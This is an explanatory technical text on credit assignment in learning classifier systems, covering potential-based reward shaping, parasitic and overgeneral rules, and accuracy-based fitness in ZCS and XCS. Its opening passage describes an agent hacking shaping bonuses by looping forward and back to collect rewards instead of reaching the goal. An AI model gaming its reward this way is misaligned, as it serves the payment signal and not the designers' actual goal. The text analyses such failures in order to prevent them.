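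This was external reward hacking, since the bonuses came from the designers. But it has the same structure as the two-rule loop with a second-price auction, because each lap creates an amount that no other entry cancels. Klassen (2016) gives a small numerical version in slides on the later theory. Four positions lie in a row, each move between them costs 1, and the final move from the fourth position to the goal earns 100. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. With a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions, the direct ride earns 106, but moving forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it always earns more by delaying the goal for one more lap.

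Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the bonuses that avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus on each move from s to s′ of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions again yield a bonus of 3 for each forward move, but a backward move now incurs an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back loses 2, as it did without bonuses. If the goal also has a potential of 9, the bonuses and penalties on every route from the first position to the goal add up to 9, whatever the route's length.

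The proof is a matter of cancelling terms. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does the potential of every other state along the way. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With a discount below 1 and bounded potentials, the first of these shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for all policies, so nearly optimal ones remain nearly optimal too.

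The surviving term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has the same form as the resale term in the price equation and needs the same treatment. Without a discount, the theorem requires every policy to eventually reach an end state with a potential of zero. (The potential of 9 at the bicycle's goal is harmless because there is only one goal, and subtracting 9 from every potential would not change any bonus.) The dead end in Xuan and colleagues' example violates this requirement because the agent never leaves it.

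With a discount, later penalties cancel the bonus for entering the same dead end. Suppose the dead end has a potential of 2, the starting state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent gains 1.8 on entering. Each further step in the dead end then brings a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and these penalties, discounted, add up to exactly −1.8. If γ is 1, the agent gains 2 on entering and keeps all of it.

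Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If a designer knows nothing else about the environment, any bonus scheme that isn't built from potentials in this way (apart from rescaling the original reward) may make a worse policy look best. They trace several well-known shaping failures to such bonuses.

Potentials can be badly wrong without changing which policy is best, but good ones speed up learning. If Φ(s) equals the true value of each state under the best policy, the reward plus bonus averages zero for the best action and less for every worse one, so the agent can tell them apart after a single step. Ng and colleagues tested a rough estimate of these values on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and report that potentials of this kind reduced learning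 time substantially.

It might seem to follow that wrong prices are equally harmless in a credit economy. A rule that pays p(s) for the right to act and resells at p(s′) makes a profit, after discounting, of

reward + γp(s′) − p(s),

which is a shaped reward with prices as potentials (and also the form of the error signal that trains many critics). Add these profits up along a whole path and the prices cancel, just as the potentials do. But no rule in a credit economy adds them up. The shaping theorem concerns a single agent that collects every bonus and later pays every charge, whereas a rule keeps the profit from its own step and leaves the rest to others. The rule that sold the dead end for 2 has already been paid, and any loss falls on the rules that bought it.

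## Why do parasitic rules survive even when payments balance?

A rule can sell a dead end at a profit only if the buyer overvalues it. But a parasitic rule can also profit from a buyer whose bid is exactly right. Holland argued in 1985 that such a rule goes broke, and his argument works as long as the rule acts alone. When many rules act on the same step, as a classifier system allows, balanced payments no longer protect the useful ones.

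### A false signal

Holland makes the argument using abstract rules, but the delivery robot makes it easier to follow. Suppose the drop-off rule has two conditions. One matches a detector message that the door is open, and the other matches the message "ready" from another rule. The door rule opens the door and posts "ready". A parasitic rule also posts "ready" but does not open the door.

When the parasitic rule acts on its own, the door is usually shut, so the drop-off rule stays inactive and pays nobody, but the parasitic rule has already paid for the messages it matched. If it bids a tenth of its strength each time and receives nothing, its strength falls from 100 to below 1 after 44 actions, and almost any competitor can outbid it.

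Holland says only that this will "often" happen, since the environment may be in the right state anyway. Suppose the door is already open one time in five and the drop-off rule bids 50. The parasitic rule then earns 10 per action on average and settles at a strength of about 100, compared with 500 for the door rule. So it keeps some strength, but it has earned that strength, because when the door was already open, the drop-off rule needed the message and no other rule had posted it.

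### Both rules act at once

Holland mentions in a parenthesis "a more interesting case" in which the useful rule and the parasite become active together, but he does not analyze it. His payment formula is enough to work out what happens.

Suppose the parasitic rule responds to the same detector messages as the door rule. Both can act, because only the door rule needs the robot's arm. When the door opens, both rules have posted "ready", and the drop-off rule pays its 50. The program splits this equally between them, so each receives 25 and settles at a strength of 250. Nobody could tell from their strengths which rule opens the door, and a genetic algorithm that picks parents in proportion to strength is equally likely to breed either.

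The robot still delivers its parcels, so at first the parasitic rule doesn't reduce the system's reward. But the door rule now bids 25 instead of 50. If another rule leads to a separate reward of 30 and bids accordingly, it outbids the door rule, and the robot earns a reward of 30 instead of 50, even though every payment has balanced.

### Four useful rules and a fifth

A parasitic rule may survive without payments from other rules, because Holland's 1985 scheme divides external reward equally among the active rules, whatever they did.

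Suppose four useful rules together earn a payoff of 100. Each receives 25, bids 20 and makes a profit of 5. A fifth rule then becomes active on the same step and interferes, lowering the payoff to 90. Each of the five now receives 18. The fifth rule makes a profit if it bids less than 18, while the useful rules lose 2 each time they act. If the fifth rule bids 10, the five bids add up to 90, and their suppliers receive exactly 90.

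The useful rules don't run out of strength, because their bids shrink as their strength falls. If every rule bids a tenth of its strength, all five settle at a bid of 18 and a strength of 180. Without the fifth rule, the other four would have settled at a strength of 250.

The fifth rule could do far more damage and still come out ahead. If it lowers the payoff by d and bids b, it makes a profit whenever

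(100 − d) / 5 > b.

At a bid of 10, it could reduce the payoff from 100 to 51 and still make a profit of 0.2.

More such rules can then follow. The table assumes that each one lowers the payoff by another 10.

| Parasitic rules | Payoff | Share of each active rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 90 | 18 |
| 2 | 80 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 |

If a new rule can act for a bid of 5, joining is profitable until there are five parasitic rules, and by then the system has lost half its reward.

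Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons, as Baum first did in 1996. The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized the term in 1968 with the example of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Here the shared resource is the payoff. When the fifth rule joins, it collects 18, but the four useful rules lose 7 each, or 28 in all, so the system earns 10 less in total.

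Baum and Durdanovic trace the problem to ownership. Because many rules are active when the reward arrives, there is "no clear title to reward", and any rule can profit by being active at that moment. The best arrangement for the system is four rules, but it is unstable because a fifth rule gains by joining. Conservation fixes only the total that the rules share, so it doesn't stop the fifth rule from taking a portion.

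### Do such rules appear in practice?

The arithmetic shows that parasitic rules can profit, but we need experiments to learn how often a genetic algorithm produces them. The most direct evidence is in Robert Smith's *Memory Exploitation in Learning Classifier Systems* (1994). Smith gave a classifier system a task it could do only by using internal messages as memory. The genetic algorithm developed a fairly effective set of messages, but parasitic rules directly limited the system's performance. Smith concluded that such rules may be inevitable when a system has to invent its own internal messages. This fits the false-signal example, in which any rule could post "ready" whether or not the door was open.

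The rest of the evidence is indirect. Baum and Durdanovic write that classifier systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, citing a 1989 critical review of the field by Wilson and the engineer David Goldberg. Parasitic rules would explain that failure, since they take money from the rules in a chain, but so would several other things.

One problem is that credit moves slowly along a chain. Another, which Baum and Durdanovic point out, is that a set of rules can work perfectly well and still be unstable as an economy. A person writing rules would naturally give urgent ones high bids so that they take precedence. If an urgent rule bids 40 and then hands over to a routine rule that bids 20, it loses 20 each time and eventually loses its precedence, even though no parasite is involved.

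Justin Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, blames the rules' indifference to risk. Such a rule treats a guaranteed income of 10 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of 100. Smith, an economist, built a mathematical model of bidding and concluded that this indifference makes both long chains and partnerships between general and specific rules unstable. In the model, a rule can also spread despite predicting its income badly, as long as its behavior brings in enough strength to reproduce.

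Forrest and Miller (1989), in *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems*, modeled the rules as a network. Each possible message is a node that is on when the message is on the message list and off otherwise, and the rules determine which nodes switch on next. This mapping preserves the system's behavior and lets researchers count chains and find loops of messages that keep one another going without new input.

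Forrest and Miller applied the method to classifier systems that had learned a letter-prediction task. In a preliminary analysis, they found no significant increase in internal structure, even after a good deal of learning. They suggest that the systems may have solved the task without internal chains of reasoning. The experiment did not look for parasites. We would expect few chains if parasitic rules had deprived them of credit, but also if credit had never reached the early links or if the task didn't need chains.

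### Taxing activity

Taxes are the easiest of the proposed remedies to add, but Holland and Burks's taxes on bidding and acting can remove a parasitic rule only if they take more credit from it than from the useful rules.

Suppose a payoff arrives on every tenth step, a parasitic rule's share is 18, and the rule bids a tenth of its strength each time it acts. If it acts on all ten steps, its strength settles at about 28 just after the payoff. If it acts only on the step with the payoff, it settles at 180, the same as a useful rule. Ordinary bids therefore already penalise constant activity heavily. A flat tax of 2 per action would bankrupt the rule that is always active, but the well-timed parasite and the useful rules would all settle at 160.

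A genetic algorithm working under such a tax would therefore favor parasitic rules with good timing. Eurisko's H59 had such timing, since it added its name only to conjectures that already looked good. Raising the tax doesn't solve the problem, because it drains useful rules at the same rate. Baum and Durdanovic had to keep the tax in their economy very small, because the population collapsed to essentially random agents when money left the economy too fast.

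### Dividing the payoff differently

Equal sharing lets some parasitic rules survive, but it works better than no sharing. If every active rule received the full payoff, the first parasitic rule would collect 90 and the second 80. At a bid of 5, joining would be profitable until there were nine parasitic rules and the payoff had fallen to 10. With equal sharing, the number of parasitic rules stopped at five, which left the payoff at 50. Forrest and Miller write that competition forces rules into uncrowded, productive niches. Sharing has this effect because each rule that joins a niche makes it less profitable for the next.

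The program could also divide the payoff in proportion to the bids. Suppose the four useful rules bid 20 each and the parasitic fifth rule bids 5. The bids total 85 and the payoff is 90, so every rule gets back about 1.06 times its bid. The parasitic rule's profit is 0.3, whereas equal shares would have given it 13. The useful rules now make a small profit too. Since every rule earns the same rate of return, the parasitic rule no longer grows at the others' expense, but it keeps its 6 percent of the group's strength indefinitely.

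A parasitic rule loses money only if the division of the payoff depends on what each rule contributes. One obvious method is to pay each rule the difference between the actual payoff and what the system would have earned without it. The fifth rule then receives −10, which correctly identifies it as the parasite. If the payoff needs all four useful rules, each of them receives 90, because the system would earn nothing without it. These payments add up to 350 when only 90 came in, so the program would have to create the other 260, which breaks conservation.

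A method published by the economist Lloyd Shapley in 1953 avoids the conflict. It adds the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average change in payoff its arrival causes. The fifth rule lowers the payoff only when it arrives last, which happens in a fifth of the orders, so it receives −2. The useful rules receive 23 each, which brings the total to exactly 90.

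A system can therefore conserve credit and still make parasitic rules pay, but the information needed to do so is hard to get. Shapley's method requires the payoff for every combination of rules, which means 32 combinations for five rules and more than a million for twenty. A classifier system receives the payoff for one combination at a time, and the bucket brigade doesn't record payoffs by combination.

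### Grouping rules into firms

Rules in a chain depend on one another's payments but compete to reproduce. Wilson and Goldberg therefore proposed in 1989 that cooperating rules should form groups, which they called corporations. A group's income reflects what its members achieve together, so a parasite lowers the income of its group. Robert Smith tested a version of the idea against parasites, with promising preliminary results.

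How much a firm helps depends on how the program pays it. Suppose the four useful rules form a firm and the fifth rule stays outside but remains active. If the program still pays each rule equally, the outsider collects 18, as before. If it counts the firm as one participant, the outsider collects half the payoff, or 45, so forming the firm more than doubles the outsider's income. A firm therefore needs both a common account and the right to exclude outsiders from the reward.

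The extreme version puts the entire rule set into one firm. *On Using Genetic Algorithms to Search Program Spaces* (De Jong, 1987) calls this the Pittsburgh approach, after the university where De Jong and his students developed it. The genetic algorithm breeds whole rule sets according to how well each performs the task, while in Holland's "Michigan approach" it breeds individual rules. Because every rule belongs to the set, no outside rule can take a share, and selection does not depend on internal credit.

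Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two rule sets, one that earns 100 and one that contains a parasite and earns 90. If they reproduce in proportion to payoff, the second is about a tenth as common as the first after 22 generations. Selection on payoff would not remove a rule that does neither harm nor good, but De Jong mentions a bonus that keeps rule sets small, which would count against such rules.

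Westerdale (1985), in *The Bucket Brigade is not Genetic*, analysed a related scheme that tests long strings of rules from the same starting state and gives each string as many offspring as the payoff it earned. The scheme then breaks up the offspring and makes each rule more available in proportion to how often it occurs among them. A parasitic rule that lowers a string's payoff from 100 to 90 would gain 90 copies for every 100 that a harmless rule gained in its place, so it would lose ground over many strings.

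Westerdale contrasts the string scheme, in which only the external payoff counts, with the bucket brigade, which rewards subgoals and so misdirects credit when a subgoal's price is wrong. The comparison is theoretical and assumes a fixed set of rules.

All these schemes lose some of the advantages of a credit economy. They have to test a whole group of rules to learn anything about one rule, and a good rule in a bad group does badly. In 1987, De Jong reported the prevailing view that breeding whole sets of rules suited offline work, where a drastic change in behavior does no harm, and that Holland's approach suited systems that must keep working while they learn. He added that nobody yet had enough experience to be precise about the trade-offs.

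### One actor at a time

Baum's remedy is to let only one agent act at a time and collect whatever reward arrives. In his Hayek machine, which follows this principle, each agent has to buy control of the whole world before it can act. The fifth rule could then no longer act alongside the other four, and would have to win and pay for its own turn. If it could collect only 90 where another rule could collect 100, the better rule could outbid it and still make a profit. The better rule may not do so, however, as the robot's clumsy drop-off rule shows.

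Banning rules from acting together removes the commons, but it also excludes the bridging rules Holland relied on to speed up credit assignment. His general "going home" rule has the same payment record as a well-timed parasitic rule, and the ban blocks both.

A useless rule can also take a turn in the sequence, as the robot's lamp rule did. The lamp rule can keep its turn if the drop-off rule waits for its message. If the drop-off rule can act without that message, the two compete for the same turn, and the drop-off rule can bid 7.5 against the lamp rule's 7. That would remove the lamp rule from the sequence and save the drop-off rule half a unit.

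ZCS offers a compromise, because the rules that share a reward have all recommended the same action. A rule that joins the group can't interfere by recommending a different action, so a payoff of 100 stays at 100 and a fifth rule only reduces each share from 25 to 20. The fifth rule also doesn't change the group's chances of being chosen in the long run, because the group's total strength depends on the payoff and not on the number of rules. But it may also match situations where the same action is a mistake, and it carries the strength it gained here into them.

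## Does judging rules by accuracy instead of strength remove the problem?

A rule can carry strength from one situation into another without exploiting another rule. An overgeneral rule applies in too many situations and is right in only some of them. The rewards it receives where it is right can make it strong enough to displace a better rule where it is wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions equally often. Turning left at the first earns 1000. At the second, turning left earns nothing and turning right earns 100. One rule turns left at every junction, and another turns right at the second. The left-turning rule earns 500 on average. If its strength moves a fifth of the way towards each new result, it ends up varying between 444 and 556. That is always more than four times the strength of the right-turning rule, so the robot turns left at the second junction and misses out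 on 100 every visit.

Nothing in this example creates credit, because all the overgeneral rule's strength comes from external reward and every payment can balance. Holland's specificity factor doesn't help for long, because a rule's strength adjusts until its average bid matches its average income. The overgeneral rule has the higher average income as long as more than a tenth of its turns happen at the first junction. At 11 percent, the rule and the robot both average 110 per junction, but the robot could have averaged 199 by turning correctly at both junctions.

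An auction with a single winner can correct the mistake if a third rule appears that turns left only at the first junction. That rule earns 1000 each time and outbids the overgeneral rule there, so the overgeneral rule is then used only where it fails. ZCS lacks this correction because rules that recommend the same action share the reward, so the overgeneral rule keeps gaining strength at the first junction and using it at the second.

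### Breakdowns in a corridor

Cliff and Ross showed how much damage such rules can do. In their experiments, a simulated animal moves on a grid of trees, food and empty cells. It senses the eight neighbouring cells, which gives ZCS a 16-bit input, and tries to move into one of them. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1000 and ends the trial. In the two mazes from Wilson's paper, ZCS soon found routes that were nearly as short as possible. In some other mazes, though, populations of rules that had learned the task well suddenly stopped working.

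Lucky exploration was one possible cause. When two positions look the same, a bad move occasionally succeeds, and a run of such successes can weaken the better move. To rule this out, Cliff and Ross built a corridor of 18 empty cells with food at one end. Every cell looked different, and in each cell only one of the eight moves led closer to the food. They expected this to be easy, but ZCS could not learn it reliably. They then tried shorter corridors, running ZCS ten times at each length, with 10,000 trials per run.

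| Cells in the corridor | Average performance |
|---|---|
| 6 | Learns much as in Wilson's mazes |
| 9 | Occasional short lapses |
| 10 | One lapse almost back to the untrained level |
| 13 | Lapses merge into long bad periods |
| 14 | Only very rarely close to the optimum |

In corridors of more than 11 cells, the animal took more steps than a random walk during its worst lapses. In one run with 13 cells, it learned a nearly optimal route, but then did worse than a random walk for about 500 trials, starting around trial 8520.

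Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes, the first of which they call greedy classifier creation. Every trial passes through the cell next to the food, but only a trial that starts at the far end has to visit the last cell. In a corridor of 14 cells, an animal that always moves correctly therefore visits the nearest cell 14 times as often as the farthest. The discount also leaves rules for the farthest cell with about 1/85 of the reward. So the genetic algorithm keeps breeding rules for cells near the food and deletes the weak rules for distant cells to make room.

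If ZCS deletes the last rule for a cell, it has to write a new one with a random action, which is right one time in eight. The new rule starts at the population's average strength, and ZCS tries another only when the matching rules fall below half that average. A rule that keeps sending the animal into a tree loses only about 6 percent of its strength per step, because it gives up a fifth of its strength and gets most of that back on the next step. Each wrong guess therefore lasts about 12 steps. With seven wrong guesses on average, the animal spends more than 80 steps in a corridor that should take 7 or 8.

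This explains one terrible trial but not 500 in a row, since by the end of the trial ZCS must have found the right move for the cell. Cliff and Ross attribute the long failures mainly to the second cause, conflicting overgeneral rules. For example, the second and seventh cells from the food differ in only two of their eight neighbours. A rule that ignores those two neighbours matches both cells, but the animal should go south in one and north in the other. Such a rule grows strong near the food and then overrules the weaker, correct rules farther away. A rule with ten times the average strength would also need about 50 steps to weaken enough for ZCS to try something else.

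They tested this explanation by training ZCS for 5000 trials in a corridor of four cells and then examining its rules in the corridor of 18. ZCS had never met the cells beyond the fourth, yet its rules strongly recommended wrong moves in eight of them. (In the eighteenth cell, an overgeneral rule happened to be right.)

Similar collapses occurred in a simulated world where the animal moved continuously and steered by a landmark, so the grid did not cause them. Cliff and Ross's program could create some credit, because it gave credit to earlier rules according to the strongest group available, but neither cause depends on this. A rule can be strong near the food and wrong elsewhere even if every transfer of credit balances.

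### How XCS calculates fitness

The idea of judging rules by their predictions is as old as classifier systems. Bull and Hurst point out that in the first working one, which Holland and Judith Reitman described in 1978, a rule received payoff only if the reward was at least as large as the rule had predicted. Holland's later design dropped this test. By the 1990s, other researchers had begun to doubt whether strength was a good way to judge rules. Muruzabal (1993), in *Inference in Classifier Systems*, warned that strength depends so heavily on context that it might not be a solid enough basis for breeding rules.

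Wilson's XCS (1995) separates two quantities that strength had combined. Each rule has a prediction p of the return its action will bring and a fitness F that depends on the prediction's accuracy. It also has a running estimate ε of its prediction error. As in ZCS, the rules that match the current input and recommend the chosen action form an action set. In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs give the updates for each rule in that set. The target P is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action on the next step.

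1. The error moves towards the latest miss: ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε).
2. The prediction moves towards the target: p ← p + β(P − p).
3. The program converts the error into an accuracy κ. If ε is below a threshold ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise κ falls steeply as ε rises.
4. It divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set, which gives a relative accuracy κ′.
5. The fitness moves towards the relative accuracy: F ← F + β(κ′ − F).

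The constant β sets the speed of learning. For a new rule, XCS uses a plain average of the first few relative accuracies before it switches to the formula in step 5.

With common settings, the accuracy of a rule whose error exceeds a threshold of 10 is

κ = 0.1 × (10/ε)⁵.

The overgeneral rule at the junctions predicts about 500 and receives either 1000 or 0, so its error is about 500. Its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)⁵, or about 3.2 in ten billion. The rule that turns right at the second junction always correctly predicts 100, so its accuracy is 1.

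These two rules never share an action set, however, since one turns left and the other right. The overgeneral rule competes instead with a rule that turns left only at the second junction and correctly predicts a reward of 0. Once XCS has such a rule, that rule gets nearly all the relative accuracy for turning left there. XCS rates each action by the average prediction of the rules that propose it, weighted by fitness, so left scores almost 0 against 100 for right, and the robot turns right.

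Until the rule that predicts failure exists, the overgeneral rule is the only one in its action set. Dividing its tiny accuracy by itself gives a relative accuracy of 1, and XCS rates turning left at 500. The protection therefore depends on XCS having tried the bad action often enough and bred a rule that predicts its result. To explore, XCS commonly chooses actions at random in about half of its trials.

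XCS also changes the genetic algorithm to pick both parents from one action set, so a rule for a cell far from the food doesn't compete with rules for cells next to the food to become a parent. XCS is more likely to delete rules from crowded action sets, which counteracts greedy creation. General rules belong to more action sets and so have more chances to breed, but this still gives them an advantage only while they stay accurate.

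### The shape of the accuracy function

Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, reconstruct how Wilson arrived at this formula, partly from his correspondence. He first tried a step function, which gave the same low accuracy to every rule whose error exceeded a threshold. This did little to help the genetic algorithm improve bad rules, so he replaced it before publishing XCS. In the 1995 version, accuracy fell exponentially as error increased, and at a typical setting each additional 10 units of error divided it by ten.

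By the middle of 1998 he had switched to the power function. Discounting makes predictions small far from the reward, so their errors are small too. The exponential function separated small errors poorly. Doubling an error from 20 to 40 divided the accuracy by 100, whereas doubling it from 200 to 400 divided it by 10²⁰. With the power function, doubling an error above the threshold always divides the accuracy by 32.

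Basing fitness on accuracy is not enough by itself; the formula must also exaggerate differences in accuracy between rules. UCS, a relative of XCS for tasks where a trainer supplies the correct answer, sets a rule's fitness to the fraction of its answers that are correct, raised to a power. Kovacs and his co-authors describe an earlier test on the 11-bit multiplexer, a standard puzzle in which three binary digits specify which of eight others is the answer. With a power of 5, UCS did no better than it had at its random start. With a power of 10 or more, it got every training example right. A rule that is right 90 percent of the time has 59 percent of a perfect rule's fitness with a power of 5, and 35 percent with a power of 10.

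### When strength fails and when it works

The computer scientist Tim Kovacs developed a theory of when overgeneral rules win. He calls such a rule strong if it has more strength than a correct competitor, and fit if it has higher fitness. In a strength-based system, these are the same thing. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004), Kovacs compared XCS with SB-XCS, a closely matched system that selects rules by strength. He found that strong overgeneral rules are fit in SB-XCS but not in XCS. He had to simplify both systems drastically for the analysis, so his conclusions cover which rules can win but not how often they will.

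The theory locates the trouble in what Kovacs calls a biased reward function, one that pays more for the right action in some states than in others. If the robot earned 1000 for the correct turn at either junction, the overgeneral rule's average of 500 would lose to the correct rule's 1000 at both. Strength would then be a perfectly good guide. With unequal rewards, an overgeneral rule wins at the second junction if

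f × (reward where it is right) + (1 − f) × (reward where it is wrong) > reward for the correct action,

where f is the fraction of its actions that take place where it is right.

A designer could remove the bias from a task that ends after one action by making the rewards equal, but discounting reintroduces it in a task with several steps. *Strength or Accuracy?*, an earlier paper by Kovacs, shows that all but trivial multi-step tasks have biased values. In Cliff and Ross's corridor, going south is worth 710 in the second cell. In the seventh, the correct move is north, which is worth 128, while going south leads away from the food and is worth about 65. A rule that goes south equally often in both cells averages 387, three times the value of the correct move in the seventh.

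Strength-based and accuracy-based systems also differ in which rules count as overgeneral, so Kovacs, Worthy and Spears (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, argue for separate definitions. Suppose turning left is correct at two junctions but earns 1000 at one and 100 at the other. A rule that turns left at both always acts correctly, so a strength-based system doesn't treat it as overgeneral. XCS, which is accuracy-based, does, because the rule predicts 550 and is off by 450 each time. XCS will replace it with two rules that also turn left, one for each junction.

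Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig (1999), in *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, describe a related bias in people who choose between simple rules by averaging how well each has worked in the past. Rules that apply only in good times then look better than they are. Suppose one rule applies only in good times and yields 90, while another applies at all times and yields 100 in good times and 20 in bad. If good and bad times are equally common, the second rule averages 60, so people choose the first rule in good times, even though the second would earn them 10 more. Lettau and Uhlig suggest that this bias could explain why household spending responds so much to temporary changes in income.

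The general rule is better here, but it loses to a narrower one. Switching to accuracy would not immediately help, because the narrow rule's predictions are perfect and the general rule's are off by 40 each time. XCS would choose correctly only after breeding a version of the general rule restricted to good times, which would predict 100 and beat the narrow rule's 90. Lettau and Uhlig show that correcting the bias requires solving the full decision problem, or working out what each action is worth in each state. XCS attempts something close to this by estimating a value for every action in every situation it meets.

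### Sharing as a rival remedy

Strength-based systems have another defence. Bull and Hurst model a task with two inputs and two actions. For input 0, the reward is 3000 for action 0 and 1000 for action 1. For input 1, the reward is 8 for action 0 and 1000 for action 1. A rule that always chooses action 0 averages 1504, more than the 1000 that the correct rule for input 1 receives.

Without sharing, the model ends up with only the rule that earns 3000, so it has no rule for input 1. With ZCS's sharing, the overgeneral rule does not take over. Suppose 300 rules divide the 3000 and 100 rules divide the 1000 for the correct action on input 1, so that each gets 10. An overgeneral rule then gets 10 on input 0 and at most 8 on input 1, so it does worse than either kind of specialist. Crowding evens out the rewards and removes the bias that Kovacs's theory requires.

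The defence is weaker when the wrong action earns nearly as much reward as the right one. If action 0 earns 800 on input 1 instead of 8, a lone overgeneral rule gets the whole 800 and multiplies. In a simple version of the model, that rule became more common than any correct rule for that input. In a fuller version, where strengths adjust gradually, the correct rules won at Wilson's learning rate of 0.2, but the overgeneral rule won at 0.8.

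Bull and Hurst also report that, with suitable settings, ZCS performed optimally in the corridor where it had earlier failed. They argue that much of the criticism of strength-based fitness rests on results with Wilson's original settings. Cliff and Ross's breakdowns therefore reflect particular settings and don't prove that strength-based fitness must fail. Still, Bull and Kovacs describe ZCS as particularly sensitive to some of its parameters, and a user with a new task doesn't know the right values in advance.

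### Can a rule gain by being predictable?

XCS has no fixed budget of credit. When the food lies at the end of a corridor, the last rule predicts 1000, the rule before it 710, and so on. No rule loses anything by supporting the prediction of the rule before it. In a corridor of 14 cells, the predictions for the correct moves alone add up to about 3420 for a single reward of 1000, and every duplicate rule adds more. Rules do compete for fitness, because the relative accuracies in an action set add up to a fixed total of 1, but no rule transfers fitness to another, and none passes back along a chain.

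Judging rules by accuracy protects the system because it checks each rule's prediction against what happens next. A rule can no longer multiply just because it receives a lot of credit, which removes the main reason strong overgeneral rules spread. Parasitic rules that survived on credit from other rules lose that credit too.

But a useless rule can have excellent fitness. A rule that always sends the robot into the same tree and correctly predicts the poor result is as fit as the best rule in the population. That would be a serious problem in a strength-based system, but XCS tolerates it because it doesn't choose actions by fitness. The rule's high fitness gives more weight to its low prediction, which keeps the robot away from the tree. Such rules also expose overgeneral competitors.

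Judging rules by accuracy takes more space. In a corridor of 14 cells with eight moves each, a full map covers 112 combinations of cell and move, though only 14 of those moves are worth making. General rules can cover many of the remaining combinations, but a strength-based system can often leave those combinations out.

Fitness still has some influence on the choice of action, because XCS weights the predictions by it. A rule with a high prediction and undeserved fitness could therefore mislead the system. This can happen when rules form a loop that earns no reward. Suppose two rules lead to each other's situations, both predict 500, and the discount factor is 0.99. XCS compares each prediction with a target of 495 and records an error of 5. That is below the threshold of 10, so XCS counts both rules as perfectly accurate. Their predictions decline slowly. At a learning rate of 0.2, each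 rule needs almost 350 updates to halve its prediction. While the predictions remain above 400, XCS prefers the loop to an action that earns a real reward of 400. Without discounting, the error would be zero and the predictions would never fall.

Accuracy therefore fails to reveal false values in a closed loop, just as balanced payments do. With Wilson's discount of 0.71, however, the first prediction error would be 145, and the false values would soon disappear.

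### Long chains, look-alike states and noise

Cliff and Ross expected XCS to be more robust than ZCS on long chains. Alwyn Barry (2002) tested this in *The Stability of Long Action Chains in XCS*, using artificial environments of increasing length. XCS could learn the best route when its rules contained no wildcards. When Barry allowed it to generalise, it could handle only fairly short chains, because overgeneral rules came to dominate.

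A fixed error threshold can produce this effect. With a reward of 1000 and a discount of 0.71, the correct move is worth 16.4 in the thirteenth cell from the food and 11.7 in the fourteenth. Suppose a rule makes the correct move in the thirteenth cell but walks into a tree in the fourteenth, a move worth 8.3. The rule predicts the average, 12.3, and is off by about 4 in each cell. That error is within the threshold, so XCS treats the rule as perfectly accurate, and in the fourteenth cell its prediction is higher than the correct rule's 11.7. XCS was supposed to eliminate strong overgeneral rules like this one. A threshold of 1 would reduce the rule's accuracy to about 1 in 11,000, but to choose it the designer has to know how small the relevant values will be.

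States that look alike cause a different problem. If two positions produce the same input, and the reward for an action is 1000 in one and 0 in the other, no rule can predict the reward. All the matching rules have large errors, but XCS bases fitness on their accuracy relative to one another, so together they still get a full share of fitness. A rule can therefore have high fitness without being accurate.

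ZCS has an unexpected advantage over XCS in mazes where some positions look the same but require opposite moves. ZCS picks actions at random in proportion to strength, so when Cliff and Ross ran it in such mazes without memory, it could learn to choose between the moves with nearly the best probabilities. XCS, when it isn't exploring, takes the action with the highest prediction, so it would make the same move in both positions and get stuck in one of them, at least until its predictions changed. Adding memory is the more direct solution, and Cliff and Ross found that one bit was enough for ZCS to learn nearly optimal behaviour in one such maze.

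Noisy rewards reveal a weakness specific to judging rules by accuracy. Kovacs showed that if rewards vary more in some states than in others, a designer can construct overgeneral rules that are fit in XCS but not in its strength-based counterpart. Suppose turning left at a noisy junction earns 1000 or 0 with equal chance, while turning right always earns 475. Left is better, averaging 500. At a quiet junction, turning left always earns 400.

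A rule that turns left only at the noisy junction predicts 500 and misses by 500 every time. A rule that turns left at both junctions predicts 450. It misses by an average of 500 at the noisy junction but only 50 at the quiet one, so its overall error is 275. The formula therefore rates the second rule about 20 times as accurate as the first, which gives it 95 percent of the relative accuracy at the noisy junction. XCS then values turning left there at a little over 450, so it turns right for the safe 475.

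The overgeneral rule predicts the noisy junction worse than the specific rule does, but it has gained fitness because it also makes easy predictions. SB-XCS would favor the specific rule, because its strength of 500 exceeds the general rule's 450.

### Accuracy-based systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Wilson's basic scheme, but often for a different kind of task. XCSF, which he introduced in 2002, approximates mathematical functions. Each rule covers one region of the input space and fits a simple formula to it, usually a straight line or plane. *X-KAN* (2025), which builds on XCSF, describes XCSF's fitness as favouring rules that have a small error and have absorbed many similar rules. This helps XCSF cover the data with as few formulas as possible.

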